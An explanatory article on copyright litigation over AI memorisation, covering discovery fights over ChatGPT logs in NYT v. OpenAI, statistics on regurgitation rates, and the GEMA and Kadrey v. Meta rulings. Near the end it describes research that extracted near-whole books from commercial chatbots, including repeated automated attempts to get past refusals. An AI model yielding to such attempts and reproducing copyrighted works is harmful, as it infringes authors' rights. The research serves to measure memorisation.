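The users who wrote the conversations had no say in the dispute over them. OpenAI told the court that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their finances. The logs can also contain addresses and passwords. In a November 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order.

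National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that both judges accepted that users had a real privacy interest but considered three safeguards sufficient. The sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and the protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the logs. OpenAI added its own controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case.

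Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if its details still identify someone. A message asking how to hide savings from a spouse, for example, could identify its author if it mentioned being the only heart surgeon in a particular small town. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also said in sworn statements that its process was not designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone, such as medical information.

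OpenAI relied on *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that a judge should not have ordered the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting it to relevant ones. Stein thought the users' privacy interest was weaker because they had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, whereas people on a tapped phone don't know they are being recorded. That difference is real, but people who confide in a chatbot have not chosen to share their conversations with a newspaper's lawyers.

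OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because the Times had so far managed to withhold its own staff's conversations with OpenAI's models, partly by invoking reporters' right to protect confidential material. In a letter to Wang, the publishers called OpenAI's privacy argument "a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025). Even if both criticisms of OpenAI are fair, they do not reduce the users' interest in privacy, since the users did not choose the company's legal strategy.

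### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had blacked out text in more than 19 billion places. At a hearing a month later, Wang calculated an average of over a thousand redactions per conversation, based on a count of 15.4 million conversations. She called it "mind boggling" and said that OpenAI had added layers of redaction to its usual tool until the data was "unusable". OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It produced a less heavily redacted version on January 22, 2026, but the publishers say that many of their own names and web addresses are still missing.

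The publishers also object that the sample does not match the list they had sent. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations, or 5 per cent, because it had deleted the originals while Wang's preservation order was in force, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together these come to at least 1.7 million, or about 9 per cent, but elsewhere in their brief the publishers put the total at 10 per cent and "over two million".

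### How deletion, replacement and redaction can bias the sample

Deletion distorts a rate only if users delete some kinds of conversation more than others. Suppose that ChatGPT reproduces an article in 1,000 out of 10 million conversations, or one in 10,000. If users delete a tenth of both kinds of conversation, those with articles and those without, 9 million remain, 900 of them with articles, and the rate is the same. If they delete 40 per cent of those with articles and 10 per cent of the others, about 9 million remain, 600 of them with articles, and the rate falls to one in 15,000, which is the bias the publishers fear. But if users delete 10 per cent of those with articles and 40 per cent of the others, perhaps because those are about their health or money, about 6 million remain, 900 of them with articles, and the rate rises to one in 6,700.

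Replacing deleted conversations with surviving ones restores the sample's size but not its composition. If 0.006 per cent of surviving conversations are relevant, which is the publishers' higher estimate, the delivered sample contains about 1,200 relevant ones. If the million deleted conversations had twice that rate, the original list would have contained 1,260, only 5 per cent more. If they had ten times that rate, it would have contained 1,740, and the delivered sample would understate the true figure by almost a third. Replacing a twentieth of the sample therefore changes the count greatly only if the deleted conversations were very different from the rest. OpenAI says it cannot recover them, so nobody can check this directly.

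Some conversations were lost to a processing error, which would cause no bias if it occurred at random. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, which would make copying in such conversations look rarer than it was. The cause of the error and their expert's figures are redacted in their brief, so the public cannot judge the claim.

Redaction leaves a conversation in the sample but can hide what an expert is looking for. If a tool masks every tenth word of a copied article, a search for ten-word matches finds nothing. Redaction probably affects news articles more than recipes or code, because they are full of the names, places and dates that such tools remove. It probably leads experts to undercount copying, but it could also lead them to overcount it. If a user pastes in an article and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling, the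 answer will repeat the article, and an expert who cannot read the user's message may wrongly count this as regurgitation.

Heavier redaction protects users better but makes the measurement worse. OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself would have had the same problem, because the company removes identifying details before any such search. The publishers would also have had to trust OpenAI's searches, and events in 2026 made that harder.

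### Project Giraffe and 88 million older chats

On January 27 and 28, 2026, the publishers deposed Vincent Monaco, an engineer whom OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf about its investigations into regurgitation. Monaco had already signed five sworn declarations for the court. Wang later found that his answers and the pattern of objections by OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered a second deposition, which took place on April 8.

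The first deposition had already led the publishers to ask for two more collections of ChatGPT conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. On March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off a decision on sanctions.

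Logs from before the filter are useful because they can show what the model produced without it. For the same reason, they probably overstate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles with the filter on. They also contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, so they cannot make up for any shortage of such conversations among the 20 million. OpenAI had opposed producing the collections, calling them incomplete and unrepresentative. In May 2026 it said that the larger one had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the publishers had been able to open the files for over a year without knowing what they were. OpenAI had also told them that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

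Most of what is publicly known about the April deposition comes from the publishers' sanctions brief, in which long passages of Monaco's testimony are blacked out. They allege that Monaco described a programme called Project Giraffe, which OpenAI began in May 2022, before it launched ChatGPT. According to the publishers, OpenAI had built three sets of tools by the time they sued:

- tools to search the training data for their articles
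- tools to remove personal details from ChatGPT conversations, which it had used on the 78 million by June 2023
- tests, which OpenAI called evaluations, that it ran on its collections of conversations

The test results are blacked out. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the project also included a "Bloom" filter, which detected and logged regurgitation in ChatGPT's answers soon after the Times sued. A Bloom filter stores a very large list compactly. It allows a quick check of whether a run of words is probably on the list, with occasional false alarms, but it cannot reproduce the articles the words came from.

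The publishers contrast this with what OpenAI told the court. In September 2024 its lawyers said it had no efficient way to search the training data. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that even a trial version would take dedicated engineering work. The publishers also allege that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copying attached to the complaint.

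Some of OpenAI's statements could be literally true even if Project Giraffe did everything the publishers allege. Checking answers as ChatGPT writes them does not require searching old logs, and searching 78 million prepared conversations is much easier than decompressing tens of billions. OpenAI said in early 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were asking for. In February 2026 it told Wang that the project's analysis addressed a different but "closely related" question. These distinctions do less to explain Monaco's 2025 declaration, which covered any large set of logs, including decompressed ones. If OpenAI had already searched tens of millions of conversations for copied text, the declaration was at best seriously incomplete. But the public cannot see most of the testimony that would settle the matter, and no judge is known to have found the declaration false.

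Wang denied, for the time being, the publishers' request for evaluations that OpenAI carried out after the lawsuit began. In its list of privileged documents, OpenAI describes some of the Giraffe material as prepared at the direction of its lawyers. A similar argument kept Workday's bias tests from the job applicants.

### The sanctions motion

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they call two years of obstruction. "OpenAI lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court," the Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The publishers also allege that since the Times sued, OpenAI has destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations and almost all its API logs. They say OpenAI considered how to comply with the preservation order and then took no steps to do so, although the testimony they cite is blacked out.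 At a hearing in February, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied, which is not a finding that it failed to.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI committed misconduct by compressing tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions. This complaint is weaker than the one about deletion because the compressed logs still exist. Retrieving them is slow and expensive, but the 20 million logs came from them.

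The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs for any purpose, while letting them use it to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to declare as fact that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles, to forbid OpenAI to argue otherwise, and to tell the jury so. They are also asking for their legal and expert costs. The declaration would be the most drastic measure, because the jury would have to accept an answer to one of the case's two central questions based on OpenAI's conduct in discovery rather than on a count of the logs.

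The plaintiffs in the Tesla case asked for something similar, and Judge Bloom refused because the missing data had turned up before trial. The publishers can argue that their position is worse because the deleted conversations cannot be recovered. To obtain an instruction to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, they would have to prove intent, and they cite OpenAI's statements about its search tools as evidence. They also allege that OpenAI breached the court's orders, for which the judge can impose sanctions without finding intent.

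OpenAI filed its opposition in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. It also argued that the motion mischaracterised events and presented routine discovery practices as violations, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). On its website, OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how much its staff used OpenAI's models.

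Microsoft, which the motion does not accuse of anything, told the court that the sanctions could cause it "spillover prejudice" (MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'*, 2026). Jurors who had to accept that ChatGPT systematically copies articles might well hold that against Microsoft too, as OpenAI's partner.

No ruling on the sanctions motion had been reported by early December 2026. OpenAI has also asked Stein for summary judgment, in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4. The publishers, who now claim infringement of 10.8 million works, were still waiting for that decision in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

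## The New York Times v. OpenAI: how often ChatGPT reproduces articles

After OpenAI handed over its chat logs, experts for both sides searched them for copied articles. OpenAI's expert found 24 instances in 20 million conversations. The publishers' experts also tried to force OpenAI's models to reproduce articles and, by OpenAI's account, obtained parts of just under 2.6 per cent of the works. Both results can be right, because the searches measure how often people using ChatGPT received copied text, while the publishers' tests measure what the models can reproduce when an expert tries hard to make them.

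Most of the public figures come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the brief it filed against the publishers on September 4. OpenAI also chose which of the publishers' results to include in the brief and how to describe them.

| Test | Whose expert | Size | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real chats | OpenAI | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim cases (0.00012%) |
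| Search of real chats | The Times and Daily News | not given | 0.00011% |
| Search of real chats | Ziff Davis | not given | 0.00002% |
| Search of real chats | Center for Investigative Reporting | not given | 0.000008% |
| Search of real chats | The Intercept | not given | 0.000002% |
| Prompts about articles | OpenAI | 710 articles, over 68,000 outputs | no copying |
| Adversarial prompts | OpenAI | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
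| Forced tests | The Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | over 250 million prompts | part of under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The Intercept's rate is less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have searched more than 20 million logs. OpenAI produced 108 million chats in all, including the 88 million older ones. The same rate would give about two cases in the 108 million chats.

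OpenAI's expert picked the 710 articles at random and prompted the models about them. For the adversarial test, he picked one article from each of 19 news outlets and used techniques that, in OpenAI's words, no ordinary user would think of. The publishers' experts used models that OpenAI has not released and settings that it offers only to software developers. According to OpenAI, these experts already had the articles and put titles, authors' names or passages of text in their prompts.

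### Frequency and capacity

OpenAI's rate of 0.00012 per cent can't establish how many articles its models have memorised, because a model can memorise an article that no user asks for. The Times published over 95 per cent of its works in the case before November 2015, and two-thirds of them before 1981. Few people would ask a chatbot for a news story from the 1970s, so a search of real conversations would probably find no copies of it even if the model could reproduce every word.

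The forced tests have the opposite weakness. An expert who pastes in half an article and gets the next paragraph has shown that the model can reproduce the text, but not how often people read ChatGPT instead of a newspaper, which matters to the fair use defence. British and German courts have had to decide the separate question of whether a model's weights themselves contain a copy.

The share of each article that was reproduced is a separate measure. An average of 4.4 per cent is 44 words of a 1,000-word article, but the average could include a few much longer copies. If 95 articles out of 100 yielded 1 per cent of their text and the other five yielded 69 per cent, the average would still be 4.4 per cent. OpenAI's expert would also have reached his average of 2.3 per cent if 18 articles yielded nothing and one yielded 44 per cent.

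Small percentages can also mean many articles, because the case involves millions of works. The Times alone claims infringement of 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If the forced tests covered all of them and succeeded with 2 per cent, they produced parts of about 120,000.

OpenAI compares the 4.4 per cent with a 2015 case over Google Books, which Google won even though the authors' experts had extracted 16 per cent of a book from its search tool. The comparison is imperfect because Google displayed a few lines at a time from scattered places in a book. A language model can continue a passage without a break, so a smaller share may be more useful to a reader.

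The results of the two kinds of provoked test are also hard to reconcile. If the publishers' experts extracted under 4.4 per cent of the text from under 2.6 per cent of the articles, and nothing from the rest, they averaged at most about 0.11 per cent per article. OpenAI's expert extracted 20 times as much from articles chosen at random. He used about 500 prompts per article, which may explain part of the difference. He may also have counted shorter matches, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't state in its brief how many consecutive words each expert required.

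### Scaling up from 24 cases

The 20 million conversations are a small sample of what OpenAI has stored. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the full total at "tens of billions of logs". If that means 10 billion, the lowest reading, the sample contains one conversation in 500, and the estimate for all of them is:

24 × 500 = 12,000 cases

That would be about 500 a month over the two years the sample covers. With 20 billion conversations, the estimate would double.

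Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. The standard deviation of a count of 24 is about 5, so a different random sample might easily have contained 14 or 34 cases, which would scale to 7,000 or 17,000. This range doesn't account for any bias from the deleted, replaced and redacted conversations that the publishers complain about. The estimate also leaves out business accounts and the API.

In January 2024 OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug", in a blog post that the News Plaintiffs quote. It is extremely rare as a share of all conversations, but most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to newspapers. Those conversations lower the overall rate without making copying any less likely when someone asks about an article. Before they saw the sample, the publishers estimated that 200 to 1,200 of its conversations would be relevant to their works. If all 24 cases were among them, ChatGPT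 copied text in 2 to 12 per cent of the relevant conversations. This range is based on a rough planning estimate, but a court interested in what happens when people seek news from ChatGPT would want a rate of this kind.

### What a result of zero rules out

OpenAI's expert found no copying in over 68,000 outputs about the 710 articles. This does not prove that the rate is zero. If each output were an independent trial with a probability *p* of containing copied text, the chance of finding none would be:

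(1 − *p*)^68,000

The chance of finding no copying in 68,000 outputs falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0044 per cent, or one in 23,000. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore can't rule out lower rates, and 0.0044 per cent is nearly 40 times the rate he found in real conversations. If his prompts had led to copying only as often as real conversations do, 68,000 outputs would have contained 0.08 cases on average, and he would very likely have found none.

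The outputs were not independent either. He collected about 96 per article, and if a model has not memorised an article, asking about it 96 times will not produce a copy. In the extreme case, where an article either always produces a copy or never does, the experiment amounts to only 710 trials. Finding no copies would then be compatible with copying from up to 0.42 per cent of articles, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million in the case.

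Some of the 710 articles may not have been in the training data. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works there, according to PPC Land. If the expert drew his articles from the full list, nobody has shown that the models were trained on about 300 of them.

The test is still useful evidence about ordinary use. If forced tests can extract something from 2 per cent of articles, about 14 of the 710 should be vulnerable, yet his prompts drew no copied text from any of them. This suggests that a model can memorise part of an article and still rarely repeat it when someone asks about the article.

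### The authors' books

Book authors including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin are suing OpenAI in the same court. OpenAI answered them in a separate brief, also called *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for 212 of their books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim cases, or 0.00007 per cent of conversations. The conversations contain 95 million answers, so the rate per answer would be about a fifth as high. The authors' side searched 108 million conversations and found 31 cases, or 0.00003 per cent.

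Twelve of the 14 passages were no longer than 32 words, and the other two were 67 and 122 words long. OpenAI adds that no passage was more than 0.017 per cent of a book. This is hard to reconcile with the 122-word passage, which would have to come from a book of more than 700,000 words. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, a very long novel, has about 300,000.

The authors' expert also tried to force the models to reproduce books. He used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which supplied a passage and told the model to continue it word for word. The longest unbroken text he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. That is about six pages, and more than 15 times as long as the longest passage in the real conversations, though OpenAI stresses that it is only 0.62 per cent of the novel. No model could produce that much of a novel by coincidence, so the test is good evidence of memorisation,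 even though hardly any user would write such prompts.

OpenAI says the authors suing it admit that ChatGPT does not give users complete copies or even excerpts of their books. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) makes the opposite claim in a section heading, but almost all the text under it is blacked out. Elsewhere the plaintiffs quote an OpenAI presentation, which said that the way the company trained its models made them "want to regurgitate" text. This is a fair description of training that rewards a model for predicting the next word of a real document. The quotation suggests that OpenAI knew of the tendency, but it does not show how often ChatGPT repeats a book to a user.

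### How long does a match have to be?

The number of matching words an expert requires can greatly change the count. With a minimum of 33 words, the 14 book cases would fall to two, and with a minimum of 100, only one would remain. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports from the news searches had 29 and 43 words, so a 50-word minimum would have eliminated every news case.

Small changes to the text can also hide copying from a search for runs of 16 matching words. If ChatGPT repeats 100 words of an article but changes every tenth word, 90 per cent of the words are the same, yet no matching run is longer than nine. An expert could instead count matching three-word sequences. The original passage has 98, and 70 of them, or 71 per cent, would still match.

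The Times and the Daily News combined both methods to identify copies of their articles in OpenAI's training data. According to PPC Land, they are asking the judge to rule without a trial only on articles where at least 80 per cent of three-word sequences match and the two texts also share a run of 16 words. The altered passage would fail both tests. The standard is cautious, and the publishers want a jury to consider the weaker matches. If applied to ChatGPT's answers, it would miss much loosely reworded text.

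None of these methods is designed to detect a close summary in new words. The publishers object to such summaries too, but OpenAI replies that Judge Stein has already held that two works are not legally similar if they share only facts and ideas.

### How OpenAI's safeguards affect the count

Models are most likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. OpenAI says it therefore removes duplicates before training. It also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Checking each answer against all the training data would be impractical, so OpenAI filled its Bloom filter with passages that its tests had identified as ones the models were likely to reproduce. The filter can't be relied on to stop a memorised passage that those tests missed.

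OpenAI reportedly introduced the filter soon after the Times sued in December 2023, about halfway through the period covered by the 20 million conversations. If half of the conversations took place before then and the filter blocks nine in ten copies, about 22 of the 24 cases would come from before the filter and two from after it. The rate would have fallen from 0.00022 per cent to 0.00002 per cent, so the overall figure of 0.00012 per cent would not match the rate in either period.

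OpenAI's figures show a lower rate of alleged copying in the older logs, which does not support the idea that the filter hid a much higher rate. The first round of expert reports from both sides identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, most of them from before the filter. That is about 0.00006 per cent, or half the rate in the 20 million conversations. The comparison is rough, because the experts may have used different definitions and OpenAI has called the older collections unrepresentative.

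OpenAI's expert also concluded that in 63 of the 68 cases the source of the text would have been obvious to the user. OpenAI uses this finding to dispute a separate claim that it concealed infringement by removing copyright notices.

### Exhibit J

The Times ran its own experiment before it sued. Exhibit J to its complaint contains 100 examples in which GPT-4 continued a Times article almost word for word, often at length. In a motion to dismiss in February 2024, OpenAI alleged that someone paid by the newspaper had made tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. On its website, OpenAI still accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation".

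The New York Times rejected the charge in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), saying that it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles. This is a standard way to test whether a model will output memorised material. The exhibit's one hundred long matches can't be a coincidence, so they are strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised parts of those articles. But the exhibit omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show the success rate. If the examples took 20,000 attempts, for instance, the rate was 0.5 per cent, and even that would be the rate for someone deliberately testing the model.

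At a hearing in January 2025, the publishers' lawyers made the broader claim that ChatGPT had repeated articles verbatim when asked about subjects the Times had covered, according to OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). OpenAI's most direct answer is the test with 710 articles. However, OpenAI says it kept improving its models' refusals throughout 2023 and 2024, so a later test might not reproduce what the Times saw in 2023.

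Stein let the main claims proceed that spring. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he held that the publishers' many examples, together with their allegations of "widely publicized" copying by users, made it plausible that users had infringed their copyrights. He was ruling only on the allegations and did not decide whether the examples were typical or whether the Times had obtained them fairly.

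In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and to let it depose the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). A complete record would show how many attempts failed and how much of each article the consultant supplied. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to October 30, 2026, lists no decision on the request.

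OpenAI allegedly searched the API logs for the same examples, so it may already know some of this. If it has since destroyed nearly all of those logs, as the News Plaintiffs allege, both sides will find it harder to check the consultant's account against an independent record.

### How the publishers read the evidence

The publishers maintain that regurgitation is "substantial and systematic" and that the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. They have not yet asked Stein for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers. According to PPC Land, their September brief seeks judgment on that issue only against Microsoft, because they consider it premature against OpenAI until the court rules on their sanctions motion.

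The publishers' case on training also doesn't depend on frequent word-for-word copying. *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, summarises the opposition to OpenAI's motion that the publishers filed on October 23, 2026. They argue that OpenAI copied whole articles for the same purpose as the originals, to deliver news to readers, and that OpenAI has the burden of disproving harm to their market. By their reasoning, a reader who gets the news from ChatGPT in different words may still have no reason to visit the newspaper. OpenAI responds that nobody owns the facts in the news.

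In its own brief that day, OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 cases and said the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Stein had not ruled as of early November. He may not have to choose between the counts, because OpenAI argues that rare regurgitation would not stop its training from being fair use. If he decides that frequency matters and that the evidence on it is genuinely disputed, the question could go to a jury.

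## Getty, GEMA and Meta: whether a model contains the works it was trained on

Even if ChatGPT rarely repeats an article, the model's weights may still contain it. That alone could infringe copyright, because the law restricts making and distributing copies whether or not anyone reads them. In 2025, courts in Munich, London and California heard evidence on whether AI models contained the works used to train them. The Munich court held that two of OpenAI's models contained song lyrics. The London court held that Stability AI's image generator did not contain photographs from Getty Images. In California, Meta won partly because neither side's expert could get more than short passages of the plaintiffs' books out of its models. These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts considered different models and different evidence.

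### GEMA v. OpenAI: from the output back to the weights

GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", alleging that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised them, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* explains that users could get the words just by giving a song's title and asking for its lyrics or chorus. GEMA therefore did not need discovery to get this evidence.

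OpenAI replied that its models do not store specific training data and that their weights reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It also argued that GEMA had to identify which parts of the model stored the text.

On November 11, 2025, the court ruled largely for GEMA. The models could reproduce the original wording on request, and scientific studies had shown that training text can remain in a model in recoverable form. From this, the court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the parameters, according to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*. The law firm CMS adds that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

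This inference is sound if the text could not have come from anywhere else. A prompt that contains only a title rules out the possibility that the user pasted in the lyrics, and switching off web search rules out the possibility that the chatbot looked them up. Coincidence could explain a short phrase but not several verses, which leaves the model's weights as the only remaining source. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann on this point: "There is nowhere else it could be." GEMA could therefore show that the model contained the lyrics without finding where they were stored.

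However, lyrics are an unusually favourable case for a claimant because they are short and appear on many websites, and models memorise repeated text most readily. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether the same models contained, say, an obscure novel.

The court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on Germany's text and data mining exception. It held that the exception covers assembling the training data but not memorisation in the model, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, by Thyagarajan, reports that the court did not hold users liable for the output because they had typed such simple prompts. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells.

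### Calculating the probability of a passage

GEMA's prompts worked easily. Other passages might appear once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion, so researchers measure the probability. In the standard test, they take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

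P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Here p₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the correct first one, and so on. It takes 1/P attempts on average to produce the passage once.

| Probability of each token | Length in tokens | Probability of the passage | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | less than a trillionth of 1% | about 1.1 quadrillion |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.5% | 194 |
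| 0.9 | 100 | 0.003% | about 37,600 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 2.7 |

Raising the probability of each token from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a 50-token passage more than 100 times as likely. Even 0.9 is remarkably high for ordinary prose, because many words are hard to guess. A passage with a probability of about 0.5 per cent takes 194 attempts to produce on average, but the chance of seeing it at least once in that many attempts is about 63 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 580 attempts.

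One unlikely word can hide strong memorisation. If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the probability of the exact passage is about 60 per cent. If one of those tokens instead has a probability of 0.01, it falls to about 0.6 per cent. Some researchers therefore also accept near-verbatim matches.

An expert with the weights can calculate P, however small, in a single pass through the passage, while an expert with access only to a chatbot has to prompt it repeatedly and count the successes to estimate P.

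### Kadrey v. Meta: the 50-token limit

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), experts for both sides tried to extract books from Llama, Meta's family of models with publicly downloadable weights. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them for training. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the results in his order of June 25, 2025. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models regurgitate training text and got no more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books from any model. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens from the most susceptible Llama model in 60 per cent of her tests. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

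Chhabria sometimes called the limit 50 words, but 50 tokens are usually about 38 words. The 60 per cent figure is harder to interpret. If the model continued one passage correctly in 60 per cent of attempts, it assigned the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.99, which is strong evidence that it had memorised the passage. If the expert tried many passages once each and 60 per cent succeeded, the result depends on how she chose them. The limit may also be partly a result of the test. If she asked only for the next 50 tokens, as researchers usually do, she could not have found a longer match.

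The limit mattered because Chhabria was deciding whether Meta's training was fair use, and the authors argued that readers could get their books from Llama for free. He rejected this argument because Llama could not generate enough of the books "to matter". He compared the amount with the 16 per cent of a book that people could extract from Google Books, a comparison OpenAI has also made in the newspaper case. He thought the authors might have won by showing that AI-written books would flood their market, but they offered no evidence of this for their own works. He granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim and stressed that his ruling bound only these thirteen authors.

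Chhabria therefore did not have to decide in that order whether Llama's weights contained any of the books. Meta had trained its models not to repeat copyrighted text, which can keep a book out of the answers without removing it from the weights. Earlier, he had dismissed a claim that Llama was itself an infringing adaptation of the books. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* reports that he called the argument nonsensical. A separate claim, that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them, survived. Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc* lists the case as active.

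### What an average hides

How much Llama has memorised depends heavily on the book. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had used for training. They moved through each book about 10 characters at a time, and at each position they calculated the probability that the model would generate the next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

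Researchers could extract only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of Books3 passages from the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested, which has 70 billion weights. But the same model had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. Very different patterns of memorisation can produce the same average. If all 200,000 books were the same length, a model could reach 0.6 per cent by memorising six words in every thousand of each book, or by memorising 1,200 books completely and nothing from the others.

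The result for a single book also depends on the minimum probability that counts as success. Passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent covered 91 per cent of the Harry Potter novel, but coverage fell to 75 per cent at a minimum of 10 per cent and to 43 per cent at a minimum of 50 per cent. For Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, coverage was below 0.4 per cent at all three levels.

Extracting a book in short pieces requires someone to supply much of the text as prompts. The researchers therefore also gave Llama only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel and had their software repeatedly search for the most probable continuation. The only other help they gave was a chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. Llama generated almost the entire book, with differences mostly in formatting.

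These results support Chhabria's conclusion for most of the plaintiffs' books that the researchers tested. But Llama 3.1 had memorised much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The experts may have missed this because they tested other models, or versions that Meta had trained not to repeat books. Cooper and colleagues tested only versions that had not been further trained as chatbots. Some of the researchers had ties to the industry, including Cooper, who worked for Microsoft until December 2025, and Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

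### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies add safeguards to their commercial models that might prevent this kind of extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers needed many automated attempts to get past the refusals. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Their main results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

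| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

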